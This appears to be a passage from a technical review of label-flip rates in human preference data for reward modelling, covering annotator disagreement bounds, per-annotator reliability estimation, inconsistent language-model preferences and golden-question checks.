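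This test is easier than the real problem in one respect, because the bandwidth score always favours the same crystal in a pair. The labels therefore had no Bradley–Terry randomness before the researchers planted the flips. Experts hesitate over close pairs, and the method has to distinguish this hesitation from slips. In a second test, which bears on this indirectly, the researchers trained a reward model on labels computed from a vibration frequency, with no planted flips. The model put 5.4% of 6,662 held-out pairs in the wrong order, but the estimated flip rate was 0.9%. Most of the model's errors were presumably on pairs with small margins, where the method doesn't count a contradiction as a flip.

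Finding the individual flips worked less well. The researchers ranked the comparisons by their probability of being flipped and took as many from the top as the estimated rate implied. At planted rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, that group contained 6.6, 3.4 and 1.9 times as many flips as a random selection. Only 33% to 38% of the selected labels had been flipped.

### Why a 21% gap is not label error

Among the votes collected with the training labels, 21% disagree with the bandwidth score. If the experts' intended choices differ from the score in a share x of votes, and 5% of votes are flipped at random, the recorded disagreement is 0.05 + 0.9x. Setting this equal to 21% gives x = 18%. Even at a flip rate of 9.2%, the top of the interval, x is still 14%.

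Close calls could in principle produce a gap of that size. To test this, the researchers had ten experts judge the same 200 comparisons. If two experts depart from the score independently, at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other at a rate of e₁(1−e₂) + e₂(1−e₁), which is 32% when both rates are 20%. Observed disagreement was below the predicted rate for 44 of the 45 pairs, so the experts tended to depart from the score on the same comparisons.

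This gap could arise without a shared criterion, since the experts may all struggle with the same difficult comparisons. The researchers therefore sorted the comparisons into ten groups by the difference in bandwidth score and made the prediction within each group. The predicted disagreement still exceeded the observed disagreement by 7.5 percentage points on average. They then simulated experts whose chance of choosing the crystal with the worse score could reach 50% on a hard comparison but never exceed it. The gap averaged 3.6 points across 400 simulations and never reached 7.5. Six real comparisons had at least eight votes, of which no more than 20% agreed with the score. The simulations produced 0.48 such comparisons on average and never more than four.

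Independent flips also move a vote towards an even split without reversing it, so they can't explain those six comparisons any better. The experts evidently judged by something the score leaves out. GPT-5.4, a vision-language model that was given the same images and question but not the score, provides some independent support for this. It agreed with the experts' majority on 25 of the 27 comparisons where the majority and the score differed.

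The researchers say the experts can apply their criterion but cannot write it down. However, the instructions in the training question already included part of it, defining flatter as "a wider flat region near the Fermi level", ideally isolated from other bands. The score measures energy width and does not account for isolation, so some of the 21% must come from this difference in definition.

The reward model learns whatever criterion the experts share from their votes, so the flip mixture doesn't count such disagreements as flips. An analyst who fixed the reward at the bandwidth score and fitted only ε would count many of them as flips. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reward was used to estimate it.

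A low flip rate also doesn't make all votes equally useful. The researchers steered the crystal generator with the learned reward, and a blinded rater, one of the paper's authors, compared the results with unsteered crystals. The rater preferred the steered crystal in 55% of decisive comparisons when the reward was fitted to all 3,504 votes, and in 65% when it was fitted to only the 1,172 votes that had gone through quality control. The 95% intervals overlap slightly, so chance may account for part of the gap. But if the only problem with the other votes were that 5% had been flipped at random, adding them should have helped.

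### Disagreement between annotators

People often treat disagreement between annotators as a measure of label error. If two annotators share the same reward and flip labels independently at the same rate, they disagree with probability 2q(1−q), where q is the flip mixture's probability that a label favours the better output.

| Margin Δ | Disagreement, no flips | Disagreement, 5% flips | Disagreement, 20% flips |
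|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| 2 | 21% | 27% | 40% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 12% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 32% |

At a margin of 1, two annotators with a 5% flip rate disagree 41% of the time, compared with 39% if neither ever flipped a label. On pairs with a very large margin, they still disagree 9.5% of the time, almost twice the flip rate, because either of them may flip the label.

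Disagreement does put a ceiling on the flip rate. As long as flips are independent, no pair can have a disagreement rate below 2ε(1−ε), and differences in taste or close calls only add to it. If annotators disagree in a share d of comparisons, with d below 1/2, the flip rate is therefore at most

[1 − √(1−2d)] / 2.

The InstructGPT labellers disagreed 27.4% of the time, so their average flip rate was at most 16.4%. It would be that high only if every pair had an obvious winner. If every pair instead had a margin of 1.63, the labellers would disagree just as often without any flips.

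### The 20–40% figure

Papers on noisy preferences often say that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. Cao and colleagues write that these pairs may be "corrupted or inconsistent", and credit the figure to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler. Inconsistent labels include close calls and differences in taste, so the figure covers much more than flipped labels.

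A flip rate of 20% to 40% would also be implausible for datasets like InstructGPT's. If 20% of labels were flipped independently, two annotators would disagree on at least 32% of comparisons, however easy the pairs were. At 40%, they would disagree on at least 48%. The InstructGPT labellers disagreed on less than 32%. But a disagreement rate of 20% to 40% is unremarkable, because annotators with a 5% flip rate would disagree that often on pairs with margins between about 2.6 and 1.1.

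The distinction matters when choosing a fixed ε. Suppose a developer takes 30% from this range and uses it in the mixture loss, but the true flip rate is 5%. The fitted margin would then be infinite for any group of similar pairs on which at least 70% of labels agree, and agreement reaches 70% at a true margin of about 1.

### Annotators in MultiPref

Cao and colleagues also applied RE-PO, which learns a reliability η for each annotator during training, to MultiPref, a public dataset of human preferences with 227 identified annotators in its training split. The researchers trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with every annotator's η starting at 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99.

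In all eight combinations, most annotators' estimates ended close to 1, while a minority ended much lower. Raising the starting value moved most estimates closer to 1 and narrowed the main group, but the low group remained. The estimates were slightly less spread out with Llama than with Mistral. An annotator's flip rate can't depend on which model someone trains later, so such differences come from the estimation rather than the annotators.

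RE-PO's update rule explains much of why its reliability estimates are sensitive to their starting value. Suppose an annotator flips 5% of labels, so the true reliability is 0.95, and judges only pairs with a margin of 1, which the model predicts exactly. With RE-PO's usual settings, after 50 batches that include this annotator, an estimate that starts at 0.80 reaches about 0.87, and one that starts at 0.99 is still at about 0.988. If the pairs had a margin of 4, both estimates would be within half a percentage point of the true value after the same number of batches. An annotator whose estimate starts at 0.99 and ends far lower has therefore probably contradicted the model on pairs with large margins.

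The reason for those contradictions is harder to establish. Cao and colleagues describe the low group as annotators whose labels are systematically inconsistent with the model's developing preferences. That description would fit careless annotators, but also careful ones with unusual tastes, or specialists judging a subject the model handles poorly.

On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.8% with plain DPO to 31.8% with RE-PO for Mistral, and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. With a different judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the gains were 2.7 and 4.1 points. But these results don't show that separate rates for each annotator caused the improvement, because they compare plain DPO with the complete method. On data based on UltraFeedback, where RE-PO learned a single rate for all labels, the gains were 7.0 points for Mistral and 3.3 for Llama. Separate rates may help, but testing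 this would require a run on MultiPref with one shared rate.

### Random answers from language models

Language models also give inconsistent answers when asked to compare the same things repeatedly. Chawla and colleagues had seven models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Their model of these choices allows up to five different orderings of the items, each with its own probability *a* of a random answer.

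They don't report the fitted values of *a* for the models' choices, so their work gives no flip rate for language models. In most cases, the full version, with several orderings and random answers, predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit at least as well as both the plain Bradley–Terry model and a single ordering with random answers. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives. Most of the benefit over a single ordering with random answers must therefore come from the extra orderings.

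Random answers weaken preferences without changing their order, so a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every task, the seven models violated this rule more than chance allows under any single ordering. The violations persisted when Chawla and colleagues held the prompt wording and the order of presentation fixed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, showed a pattern that no flip rate below 1/2 can produce. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

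Some of the inconsistency concerns particular items. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, its dominant ordering put Denver 41st of the 50 cities. Two other orderings, which account for 41% of its choices, put Denver third. A model with one ordering would have to treat many answers about Denver as noise, although they follow a pattern.

The human answers to the car dilemmas show how a flip rate can hide a real difference of opinion. The most common ordering accounts for 59% of the choices and favors sparing children and pregnant women. The second accounts for 26% and reverses this preference, favoring doctors and executives. If the second were the exact reverse of the first, the combined choices from these two groups would look as if they came from a single reward with a 31% flip rate. Knowing who made each choice would help reveal the disagreement, because each person's estimated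 reliability would be near 1 or near 0 instead of 0.69.

The number of orderings in the fit also affects the estimate of *a*. When Chawla and colleagues simulated choices from five orderings, the fit recovered the main structure but consistently underestimated the random-answer rates.

### Questions with known answers

A developer can check a fitted flip rate by mixing in comparisons with known answers. If one output is overwhelmingly better, practically every wrong answer is a flip, so the error rate estimates ε without a reward model. If the margin is only moderate, close calls also cause errors, so the error rate overestimates ε.

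Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that golden questions must have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They use a reward model to select the pairs whose predicted preference is furthest from 50%, and suggest having experts filter the selected pairs. They tested a reward model from the Skywork series on six datasets of human preferences. In most of the datasets, it agreed with more than 90% of the human labels on the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions.

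That agreement also puts an upper limit on the flip rate. On average, even a perfect reward model agrees with at most a share 1−ε of the labels, so agreement above 90% implies that fewer than 10% of the labels on those pairs are flipped. The limit wouldn't hold if the reward model had trained on the same labels, because it could have learned the flipped ones too. The limit also doesn't cover flipped labels on harder pairs.

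Liu and colleagues compared these realistic questions with explicit instructions, such as "Please select the first option", using 90 annotators from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. For each type of check, they separated annotators who got every check right from those who made at least one mistake. The two groups differed more in accuracy on the remaining work when the checks were realistic questions. Someone who skims the real comparisons can easily spot and follow an explicit instruction, so a flip rate based on such instructions would probably be too low.

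As with ordinary labels, a few dozen questions give only a rough estimate of one person's flip rate. An annotator with a 5% flip rate has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten questions, and even with 50 questions the standard error of that rate is about 3 percentage points. Pooling answers across a workforce gives a much more precise estimate of the average rate. With 20 questions for each of 100 annotators, the standard error would be about half a percentage point if their individual rates were similar. That would be precise enough to distinguish the crystal experts' 5% from the 20% that the approximate margins produced.

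An annotator who has trouble seeing small differences but rarely slips will still answer nearly all questions with overwhelming margins correctly. Adding questions with known but smaller margins would help separate this difficulty from slips. A rate measured under one payment scheme also may not hold under another. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, annotators who earn a bonus for passing a check reduce their effort to just enough to pass.

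Known-answer questions are also impractical when the labels come from a chatbot's ordinary users, who write their own prompts. For that setting, Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a check on averages. The service shows users answers from two models, A and B, after experts have established how often people prefer A. If that share is μ, a user who pays attention with probability η and otherwise answers at random picks A with probability

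1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

This works only if μ is estimated separately. Cai and Li point out that a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1 both pick A 60% of the time. They suggest measuring μ with a few tens of expert labels, but that leaves considerable uncertainty. If A wins 74% of 30 expert comparisons, the standard error is 8 points. A user who picks A 62% of the time then has an estimated flip rate of 25%, but lowering μ by one standard error changes that estimate to 12.5%, and raising it by one changes it to 31%. A user will also look inattentive if A and B do equally well on that user's prompts.

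Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users and used a reward model to supply the attentive answers. They ranked 400 users by estimated attentiveness and trained a language model with DPO on labels from the best 80%. When A was clearly stronger than B (μ = 0.74), this raised the win rate over the starting model from 60% to 64%. When the two were equally good, the win rate stayed at 59%, although selecting users by their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.
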